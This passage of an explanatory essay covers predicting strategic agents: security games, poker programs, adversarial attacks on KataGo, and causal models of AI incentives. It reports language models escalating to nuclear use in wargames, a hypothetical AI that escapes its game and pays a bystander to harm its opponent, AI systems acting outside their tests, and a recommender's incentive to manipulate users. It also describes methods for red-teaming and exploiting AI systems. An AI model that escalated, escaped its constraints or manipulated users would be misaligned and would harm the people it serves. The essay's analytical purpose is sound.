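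Deterrence mostly failed. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" preceded de-escalation in 27 percent of cases. The taboo against using nuclear weapons didn't have much effect, since at least one side used them in 95 percent of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Credible threats didn't reliably keep both sides cautious, although many theorists expect them to. Two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible finished their game in seven turns, while two equally credible copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

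The rules of the simulation probably account for some of this. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so the advantage of escalating was partly built in. In one scenario, the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another that "all options must be considered". The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so it is hard to tell how much time pressure alone changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. With only 21 games, some of the patterns may be due to chance. Newer models have superseded all three, and a forecaster who used these results to predict their successors would be relying on past behaviour, which misled Claude and Gemini.

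## Airport patrols and poker: acting without a prediction of the opponent

Claude and Gemini lost several games to GPT-5.2 because they relied on forecasts of what it would do. A player can sometimes do without a forecast by choosing a strategy that limits its losses whatever the opponent does. Airport police and the designers of poker programs have used such strategies.

### One guard and two terminals

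Suppose an airport has two terminals and only one guard. An attacker gains 3 if he attacks the first terminal while it is unguarded, 1 if he attacks the second while it is unguarded, and nothing if he meets the guard. The defender loses whatever he gains. If she posts the guard at the first terminal with probability *p*, her expected loss from an attack on each terminal is

first: 3 × (1 − p)  second: 1 × p

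Raising *p* protects the first terminal and exposes the second. The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 3/4. The defender then loses 3/4 on average wherever the attacker goes. This holds even if the attacker is far cleverer than the defender and knows the probabilities, as long as he doesn't know where the guard is on the day.

Now suppose she forecasts that attackers will choose the more valuable terminal, and posts the guard there every day. She loses nothing if the forecast is right and 1 if it is wrong, so her expected loss is lower than under the random schedule whenever the attacker has more than a 1/4 chance of choosing that terminal. But an attacker who watches for a week will see that the guard never moves and will choose the other one, responding to the forecast as Scriven's avoider does. He would gain nothing by responding to the random schedule.

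The attacker has a guarantee of his own. If he attacks the first terminal with probability 1/4, he gains 3/4 on average wherever the guard is, so no schedule can promise the defender a smaller loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet like this in a zero-sum game, one in which each side's gain is the other's loss, if there are two players with finitely many actions. Let *x* be the defender's mixed strategy, *y* the attacker's, and *L(x, y)* the expected loss. The minimax theorem states that

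min over x of max over y of L(x, y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y)

The left side is the smallest loss the defender can guarantee, and the right side is the largest gain the attacker can guarantee. The two are equal, and this number is called the value of the game.

The defender needs to know only her own losses to find this schedule. In Foster and Young's game, A could not work out his equilibrium strategy because it depended on how much B liked coke. Here the attacker's tastes don't affect the guarantee. But if a careless attacker always walks up to the first terminal, the defender still loses 3/4 with the random schedule, when a correct forecast would have reduced her loss to zero.

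### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to watch every road and terminal. They used to alternate their vehicle checkpoints, so one open today would be closed tomorrow, and anyone could learn the pattern. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR to choose checkpoints at random, and in November they extended it to patrols with dogs.

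Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008), in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, describe the program they built. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing. They show why commitment can help the leader with a small example, where the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff:

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
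| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at once, A is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower foresees this and plays C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing A and B with equal probability, C is worth 0.5 to the follower and D is worth 1, so he plays D and the leader gets 3.5. The leader does better because the follower can predict her probabilities.

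At the airport, the police are the leader. They don't know who might attack, so ARMOR uses a Bayesian prior over several types of attacker, perhaps 20 percent for a well-financed group that could do great damage and 80 percent for an amateur. Each type has its own payoffs and picks its best target after observing the schedule. ARMOR then finds the schedule with the highest expected payoff for the police. The largest game that Pita and colleagues built had 784 possible deployments of dogs and four types of attacker, each of which could attack one of seven terminals or stay away.

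Pita and colleagues calculated that three dog units on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six units sent to terminals with equal probability. But this result assumes that attackers behave as the model predicts. Officers also made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, mostly of people trying to bring weapons in by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment, so the arrests may not have been due to ARMOR.

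ARMOR works without information about which terminal an attacker prefers, but it assumes that he will respond perfectly to the schedule. In a zero-sum game this assumption is harmless, since any mistake he makes can only help the defender. In the airport game a mistake can hurt both sides. That game isn't zero-sum, because the two sides may value targets differently and an attacker may welcome the publicity even if the police catch him.

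In the small example above, the leader's best commitment is to play A two-thirds of the time, which makes C and D worth exactly 2/3 each to the follower. The usual method assumes that he breaks the tie in her favour by playing D, which gives her 3.67. If he plays C instead, she gets 1.67, less than she would get without committing. She can avoid an exact tie by playing A slightly less often, but this helps only if the follower notices tiny differences in payoff.

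The police may not need to know whether the attacker has watched them. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in a class of games that includes ARMOR's, the best schedule to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the police can use the same schedule against an attacker who has not seen it.

### Attackers who make mistakes

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) used an online game to test the assumption that attackers respond perfectly. Three guards protected eight gates. Each participant saw the rewards, the penalties and the probability of a guard at each gate, then chose one gate to attack. About 67 percent of choices differed from the one a perfectly rational attacker would have made.

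They then compared ways of scheduling the guards. Schedules that assumed a noisy choice rule, under which attackers usually but not always pick better targets, did significantly better than ARMOR's method in six of seven versions of the game and beat the minimax schedule in all seven. The minimax schedule generally had the best worst case, as the theory would suggest, but it didn't take advantage of people's tendency to avoid certain gates.

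A noisy choice rule is still a forecast, and it can be wrong. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) proposes a method, MATCH, that limits the damage from such errors. It assumes that the attacker will choose his best target, but requires that if he chooses another, the defender loses no more by this than a fixed multiple of what the attacker gives up. A multiple of 0 gives the minimax guarantee, and a very large one gives the same schedule as ARMOR's method. With a multiple of 1, MATCH did significantly better than the noisy-choice method in 42 of 100 new versions of the game and significantly worse in 6. The noisy choice rule had failed to fit people's choices in 83 of the 100.

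The next year, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) responded with a better forecast in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. They kept the noise but replaced expected value with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty. In the weights they estimated, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of meeting a guard deterred people as much as a loss of 2.7 points of reward. This rule fitted 51 percent of the earlier games, compared with 8 percent for the expected-value rule. Schedules based on it did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 games and worse in one. The lead shrank to 5 games against 3 when MATCH used the same weights and a carefully chosen multiple.

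Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. These experts chose more rationally than the online workers, but schedules that allowed for mistakes still had a higher average payoff than ARMOR's method in all 22 games. The new rule did significantly better than MATCH in six games and worse in three. It used weights learned from the online workers, which may be why its advantage was smaller.

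A forecast of human mistakes therefore helps when the defender has good data about similar people, but police have very little data about terrorists. The participants also had no chance to study the defender's method, whereas a patient attacker who had studied it could look for the gate it left thinly guarded.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found that noisy choice rules can help a defender even when they forecast the attacker inaccurately. They simulated attacks, without human attackers, on computer networks that contained decoys. The attacker often had several equally attractive targets, some of which harmed the defender more than others if attacked. The usual method assumes that he picks the one that is best for her. In one network, nine targets tied, with payoffs to the defender ranging from −63 to −92, and this assumption overstated her payoff by about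 17 points. A noisy choice rule avoids this error because it divides the attacks between tied targets. Schedules based on it improved the defender's results by 46 to 175 percent, including in simulations where the rule misdescribed the attacker.

### Forecasting the attacker from his own problem

Unlike the minimax schedule, *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) forecasts the opponent explicitly. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) argues that game theory often recommends expensive protection because it assumes an opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, when many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender writes down the attacker's decision problem as he would see it and gives a probability distribution to everything she doesn't know about it. A computer draws a set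 of values from these distributions, finds the attacker's best choice for that set, and repeats this many times. The defender's forecast probability for each attack is the share of draws that lead to it.

In the two-terminal example, suppose the attacker can observe the guard's schedule, and the defender still loses 3 or 1. She thinks he values the first terminal at *v* times the second, where *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10. He will attack the first terminal if *v*(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*. Her best choice is to guard it with probability 5/6. He then attacks it if *v* is above 5, which has a probability of 5/8, and her expected loss is

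5/8 × 3 × 1/6 + 3/8 × 1 × 5/6 = 0.625

This is better than the guaranteed 0.75. But if she has misjudged him and he prefers the second terminal, she loses 0.83.

The forecast becomes harder if the attacker can't observe the schedule. He has to guess *p*, so the defender has to forecast his guess. That depends on what he thinks she believes about him, which depends on what he thinks she thinks he believes. This is the regress behind level-k reasoning, and each level adds a new set of unknown utilities and probabilities. Banks and colleagues suggest that the defender stop when she has no information about the next level and treat all possibilities there as equally likely. She can also assign probabilities to different kinds of opponent, such as a third each to one who seeks an equilibrium, one who doesn't reason about her and one who reasons a single step.

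Game theorists usually end the regress by assuming both sides share a prior and know they share it. Banks and colleagues consider this unrealistic when opponents hide their plans. Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, instead let the beliefs form a loop. In their baseball example, Bob thinks Alice will follow the experts' advice with probability 0.7 and otherwise best respond to her beliefs about him, which have the same form. Gal and Pfeffer solve for choices consistent with the whole loop. A program built this way beat the top entrants from a computer rock-paper-scissors competition.

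All these methods, unlike the minimax schedule, require the defender to work out the attacker's best choice for each set of goals and beliefs she considers. She may fail to do this if he is better at planning attacks than she is.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is how much worse than the value of the game it would do against an opponent who knew it and responded perfectly. The schedule that guards the first terminal with probability 3/4 has an exploitability of 0. Guarding it with probability 5/6 has an exploitability of 0.83 − 0.75 = 0.08, and guarding it every day has an exploitability of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

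Poker players face the same choice between safety and profit. Suppose the pot contains one chip, and a player is equally likely to hold a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose. She can bet one chip, and her opponent can call or fold. In equilibrium, she bets every winning hand and bluffs with half of her losing ones, which earns her 0.75 chips on average whether he calls or folds.

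Now suppose she notices that he calls only 30 percent of the time. If she bluffs with every losing hand, she earns 1.3 chips with a winning hand and 0.4 with a losing one, or 0.85 on average. But if he realises this and calls every time, she wins 2 with a winning hand and loses 1 with a losing one, for an average of 0.5. By relying on a forecast of his behaviour, she has given up a guaranteed average of 0.75. A better player might even have folded often at first to tempt her into bluffing more.

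### Libratus and Pluribus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 possible situations, so nobody can solve it the way we solved the one-chip game. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, a program that approximated an equilibrium. It first played against itself in a simplified version of the game that treated similar hands and bet sizes as the same. After each hand, it calculated how much more it would have won with each action it had not taken, and made the more profitable ones more likely in future. This method is called counterfactual regret minimisation, and in a two-player zero-sum game the average of all the strategies it uses approaches an equilibrium.

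During a hand, Libratus worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand. Each night, it also calculated responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most often and its simplified game had left out. It did not try to predict or exploit the habits of individual players.

In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand), using a strategy that did not require it to predict the professionals' bets. The professionals could not predict its bets. They met in the evenings to look for weaknesses but found none they could keep exploiting.

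Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus extended the approach to six players. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything, because two opponents can together make a third player lose more than either could alone, even unintentionally. Pluribus also learned by playing against copies of itself. Its look-ahead search let each opponent continue in any of four styles, such as one that folded more often. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won by an estimated 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. Pluribus thus beat excellent players without the theoretical guarantee, though the evidence is weaker than for Libratus.

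Even with two players, the strength of the guarantee depends on how closely a program approximates an equilibrium. The designer of Slumbot, the computer champion of 2018, aimed for an equilibrium, but *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer program that approximates an equilibrium beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands.

### Language models at the poker table

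Language models learn mostly from text, and most have had no special training in poker. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a five-day poker tournament among nine language models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, o3 played most consistently, while most of the models had trouble with bluffing and basic arithmetic.

A model can win such a tournament because it is good at beating the other entrants, and still be easy to exploit. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) tested models against conventional programs in two simpler forms of poker. Some of the larger models matched or beat programs that weren't designed to approach an equilibrium, but a program using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation beat every model, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. The models relied on rules of thumb, got facts about the game wrong, and sometimes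 took a different action from the one their reasoning supported.

Those models are now old, and better methods may have removed some of these faults. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports expert-level play by language models without extra training or a program to calculate equilibria. Rankings also depend on what the organisers measure. *Poker Arena* (2026) scored seven leading models on nine aspects of play, and the top places went to four different models. It used only 1,000 hands, few enough for luck to matter a good deal.

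*Game Arena* (2026) describes a much larger contest between ten models, played over 900,000 hands. Each pair played the same deals from both sides to reduce the effect of luck. The instructions told the models to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. This is sensible advice, but following it requires judging whether an apparent weakness is real, and a model that departs by mistake loses the protection of the equilibrium strategy.

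### Actions that the game leaves out

ARMOR's game for dog patrols gave each attacker only eight options, attacking one of seven terminals or staying away. A minimax guarantee is similarly limited to the actions included in the game. Suppose the attacker in the two-terminal example bribes an officer to tell him each morning where the guard is. On three days in four, the guard is at the first terminal, so the attacker attacks the second and gains 1. On the other days he attacks the first and gains 3. The defender's average loss is 1.5, twice the guaranteed maximum. If she had included the bribe in the game, she would have posted the guard at the first terminal every day and lost only 1.

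Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but he knows it won't knock the board over. Even noughts and crosses has few possible strategies only if the players keep to the game. Yudkowsky imagines a program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its human opponent. Some real AI models have acted outside the tests people set for them, though by less exotic means.

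Yudkowsky notes that an agent less capable than the modeller may also surprise her in this way if it searches among options that people tend to overlook. But greater capability makes the problem worse, and Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that it is most likely in rich domains, such as human psychology, whose rules we only partly know. A defender who discovers a new form of attack can add it to the game and calculate a new schedule. She can't do this if the attack depends on facts she doesn't know, because she might not recognise it as an attack even if someone described it to her. Yudkowsky compares her to a person in the eleventh century who sees a drawing of an air conditioner and doesn't realise that it would cool a house.

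## Amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs

A strong program can lose to a legal strategy that its designers never expected. In Go, amateurs have used such strategies to beat programs that the best professionals normally cannot beat.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and later programs are much stronger. One of the strongest, KataGo, is free to download and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win, and the program then searches possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

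In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits a move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than any human. Yet the adversary ranked only around 17 kyu, a novice's level, on a public server, and it lost to a novice on the research team.

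People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur on the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. A 5-kyu player, a much weaker amateur, also reported exploiting the weakness, according to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

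### A ring of stones

The team's first adversary used a simpler trick to beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass when passing would end the game in a loss. Wang and colleagues stopped this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

The new adversary begins by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A person with a few months' experience could have saved the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it first.

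KataGo's developer, David Wu, thinks the network counts liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In an ordinary group this gives roughly the right answer. In a ring, the information travels all the way round and the same liberties are counted again, so a group with five might seem to have ten or fifteen. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, he estimated that such a method would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. He was over 70 percent confident that this explanation was broadly right. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself matters. Breaking the ring by changing the colour of a single stone could drastically change KataGo's evaluation, even when it made almost no difference to the real state of the game.

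### Foreseeing KataGo's replies

KataGo's search assumes that its opponent chooses moves as KataGo would. When the adversary's search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it instead sampled a reply from the move probabilities given by KataGo's network. For its own turns, the adversary searched for the moves that worked best against those replies.

Suppose a trap takes three turns to complete, and KataGo can escape on any of them. If its network gives the escaping move a probability of 2 percent each turn, the trap works with probability 0.98³, or about 0.94. Against a player who finds the escape nine times in ten on each turn, it would work with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A search would therefore choose the trap if it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, but not if it assumed a competent opponent.

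These forecasts were imperfect because they came from the network alone, whereas the real KataGo also searched. The adversary sometimes failed to capture a ring immediately because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended for another turn. Wang and colleagues examined five cases in which the adversary had given up a winning position against KataGo with a million visits. They then had the adversary also simulate some of KataGo's search. With 10 simulated visits it found the right move in two of the positions, and with 100,000 it did so in all five. The adversary's own search stayed the same size, so the improvement came from predicting KataGo better.

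The adversary won far less often when its model of the opponent was wrong. It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves when it played two other superhuman programs, and it won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

A player who used a copy of KataGo only to imitate its moves would win about half of their games against it. The adversary won far more because it used the copy to find KataGo's mistakes. Pelrine didn't consult a copy while playing. He only needed to predict that the program would fail to defend a ring in danger. This is an act prediction, and he could make it without being as good at Go as KataGo. It is also consistent with Vinge's principle, since KataGo is no better than a beginner at judging these rings.

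Finding the weakness took much more work than using it. Many players had studied KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it this way. Training their adversarial program took about a million games and 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

Anyone who had used ratings to forecast these games would have been badly wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with even a short search would have an Elo rating of about 4,500, and they treat 2,738 as the level of a weak professional. The Elo formula gives that professional an expected score of

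1 / (1 + 10^((4500 − 2738) / 400)) = 0.00004

or about one point in 25,000 games. The adversary was far weaker than any professional by ordinary standards, but it scored 0.97.

Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent three players who each beat one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. KataGo's rating summarized its results against ordinary opponents reasonably well, but those opponents hardly ever built rings. The public ratings of KataGo's networks still come only from games the networks play against each other, about two million games by June 2026. More of these games would make the ratings more precise but wouldn't reveal a weakness that none of the networks exploits.

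A program's average strength is how well it does against the opponents it usually meets, and its worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best at beating it. If one opponent in 10,000 knew how to use the ring and always won, KataGo's average score would fall by at most 0.0001, while its worst-case score would be 0. If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0.5, so the adversary's score of 0.97 means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47.

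More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the saving move in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. Each stopped the earlier adversaries almost completely, but none stopped a new adversary trained against the defended program.

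| Defence | Games won by an earlier adversary (%) | Games won by a new adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions containing rings | 3 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3 | 42 |
| A different kind of neural network | 2.5 | 78 |

The new adversaries' figures are for play against defended programs using 65,536 visits. The earlier adversaries faced programs that searched much less, so the table, if anything, understates the difference.

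Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. Within months the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later attacked KataGo's December 2023 network. One of their adversaries built a new kind of ring, and another found an unrelated trick. The second offered KataGo a chance to give away two stones and take one back, in a position where the rule against repeating positions made taking it back illegal. Wu added examples of both to the practice positions, and by May 2024 the adversaries' win rates had fallen to 3 percent and zero respectively. A further adversary, which used a larger ring, beat the May 2024 network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits.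 Training it and the adversaries it was built from took 9 percent of the computing power used to train the network.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, but a final adversary still won 42 percent of games. Another, trained separately with 5 percent of the defended program's computing power, won 81 percent at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defence made attacks harder, but it also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original version won 66 percent of games against the defended one.

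The third defence tested whether the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness. Each layer of this convolutional network mainly combines information from nearby points. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, in which every point can draw directly on every other. It reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that trains only against itself has little incentive to explore positions that neither side would normally create.

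*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports more success with a network that combines the two designs. In games starting from 24 openings, the network cut the original adversary's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. But that adversary was an old one, and all three of Tseng and colleagues' defences had also passed tests against old adversaries.

Most of the successful new attacks still used rings. Wu pointed this out about two of them in a comment on *Beyond the board*, and doubted that it matters much which variant an adversary finds. A person who understands why rings are dangerous can defend against all the variants, but the programs seem to have learned to recognise only particular kinds of ring.

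### KataGo in 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Volunteers have kept training KataGo since then, and two strong new networks appeared in March and April 2026. Apparently nobody has published a test of whether a newly trained adversary can beat them. Nobody has shown that the weakness is gone, but we can't tell from the old win rates how serious it is now.

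In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul, playing ordinary Go. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he had studied the program for months, and many experts had said even one win would be a success. Some analysts thought a human might need six extra stones.

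Shin had studied KataGo but could not foresee all its moves. KataGo's second move in the first game surprised him, and he lost. He said afterwards that the move was perhaps a one-point mistake but had made a month of preparation useless, as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. In the second game, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* explains that this limited the variations KataGo could produce later. Shin made prediction easier by steering the game into positions he already knew, though he still had to outplay KataGo in a fight in the centre. He also observed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, which is useful for a player protecting a lead to know. After the match he said he still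 couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two extra stones.

### Fixed targets and repeated attempts

One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objects that people carried out a strategy that another program had found with a great deal of computing power, so they didn't really outwit KataGo. This is a fair description of Pelrine's wins, so they are poor evidence that an unaided person can find such a weakness. They do show that once a weakness is known, a much less capable player can understand it and use it to predict the program.

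A more serious objection is that KataGo was an unusually easy target. It couldn't learn during play, so the same trap would keep working. The attackers could also consult its network as often as they liked and play a million practice games without consequences. A human champion would become suspicious after losing a few ring-shaped groups, and might hide his habits or play differently once he knew someone was studying him. An agent that did this would be much harder to predict from its past games. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still looking for a weakness.

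Some of these conditions hold for AI systems in use. Most language models' weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed between releases, although the models can use earlier parts of a conversation, and some store notes between conversations. Anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy of an open-weight model and test it indefinitely. Users of a closed model can usually see only its outputs, and the company can limit their attempts or block their accounts. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) found that a strategic attacker's success against language-model agents rose steeply with more attempts, whichever defence the agents used.

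Keeping a model's weights secret gives only partial protection. People have used the ring strategy to beat FineArt, a Go program whose code is not public, although the original adversary learned the strategy by playing only KataGo. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one. This works only if the two systems share the weakness, and the attacker may need to adapt the method, as Pelrine did when he beat Leela Zero.

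The developer of a closed model has the best access, since it can run as many copies as it can afford and query them directly. It can search for failures before release, much as Wang and colleagues did. But Go has a fixed board, a short list of legal moves and a clear winner, so it was clear when the adversary had found a mistake. A developer testing a general-purpose model has to decide which situations to try and what counts as a failure.

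## A medical AI moved to patients it has not seen

A hospital that wants to use a medical AI on a new group of patients can't test it as freely as the researchers who beat KataGo, who could play a million practice games and try any position they liked. The hospital may have complete records of how the AI's old patients fared under each treatment, but none for the new group. Bellot and colleagues prove that such records often aren't enough to determine the AI's next choice. Several models of the AI fit everything its observers have seen but predict different choices. The AI in their example need not be more capable than its observers, and it doesn't respond to their forecasts.

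### Structural causal models and influence diagrams

A structural causal model consists of observed variables, hidden variables with fixed probabilities, and an equation for each observed variable that gives its value in terms of the others. No variable can cause itself, even indirectly. To represent an intervention, the modeller replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This separates observing a value from setting it. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't cause rain.

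An influence diagram adds a decision, which has no equation until the agent chooses a policy, and a utility, which the agent tries to maximise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. Its main arrows are

posts → user's opinions → clicks  and  posts → clicks

They prove that an optimal agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility. The user's opinions lie on such a path, so the system may gain by changing them.

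Suppose that users click on neutral posts 40 percent of the time. Calm users click on political posts 30 percent of the time, but political posts make users angry, and angry users click on them 60 percent of the time. A modeller who knows these figures predicts that the system will show political posts. If posts did not affect them, users would stay calm and click on political posts only 30 percent of the time, so the system would show neutral ones.

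Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. This removes the arrow from changed opinions to the reward, so the forecast is now that the system will show neutral posts. The incentive to change opinions will return if the separate model's predictions reflect the effects of earlier posts.

Influence diagrams can also show what an agent will respond to. In another example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade, so an optimal program that is given the school will make predictions that depend on race. If the university withholds the school, the incentive to respond to race disappears.

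The modeller has to know the direction of each arrow in the diagram. Without numbers, the diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

### Two models that fit the same records

Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI that gives each patient treatment 0 or treatment 1. Blood pressure is in one of two states, also numbered 0 and 1, and the AI's utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. A hidden variable, which might reflect fitness or attitudes to health, divides the patients into five equally common types.

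The example assumes that the AI is grounded, meaning that for each treatment, its internal model assigns the observed variables their true probabilities. This is plausible for an AI that learned by trial and error on these patients. The hospital then considers using the AI for people who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in state 1. The table shows who recovers in the original setting, and who would recover with the second drug according to two possible internal models.

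| Patient type | Original blood pressure | Original setting: treatment 0 | Original setting: treatment 1 | Second drug, model A: treatment 0 | Second drug, model A: treatment 1 | Second drug, model B: treatment 0 | Second drug, model B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | state 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | state 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | state 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
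| 4 | state 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | state 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit the original records, and they agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already in state 1. They differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen in state 1. If the AI has model A, it will choose treatment 1 for people on the second drug, because it expects 80% of them to recover instead of 20%. If it has model B, it will choose treatment 0, because it expects 80% to recover instead of 40%.

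Among the original patients in state 1, everyone recovered on treatment 1 and only half did on treatment 0. These records alone are not enough to predict that the AI will choose treatment 1, because those patients reached state 1 without the drug and may differ from the others in ways that also affect recovery.

Working out the best treatment under either model takes only simple arithmetic, so Vinge's principle doesn't explain why the AI's choices are hard to predict. Even a superintelligent observer with only the records could not tell which model the AI has, though it could describe more of the models that fit the records.

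### When an observer can rule out a treatment

The AI's preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, calculated for the new setting using the AI's own model. The observer can rule out a decision if some other decision has higher expected utility under every model that fits the evidence. If there are only two treatments, ruling out one leaves only the other, so the AI is strongly as well as weakly predictable.

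Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention sets some variable to a known value *z*. Let P_d(z) be the share of patients on treatment *d* who already had that value, and P_d(recover, z) the share who had it and recovered. If the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment *d\** if and only if some other treatment *d* satisfies

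P_d(recover, z) − [P_d\*(recover, z) + 1 − P_d\*(z)] > 0

The first term is the worst case for *d*, in which nobody whom the intervention moves to *z* recovers. The bracket is the best case for *d\**, in which all of them do. In the example, 40 percent of patients were already in state 1. The lowest possible gap between treatment 1 and treatment 0 is

0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

and the lowest possible gap the other way round is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Neither is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

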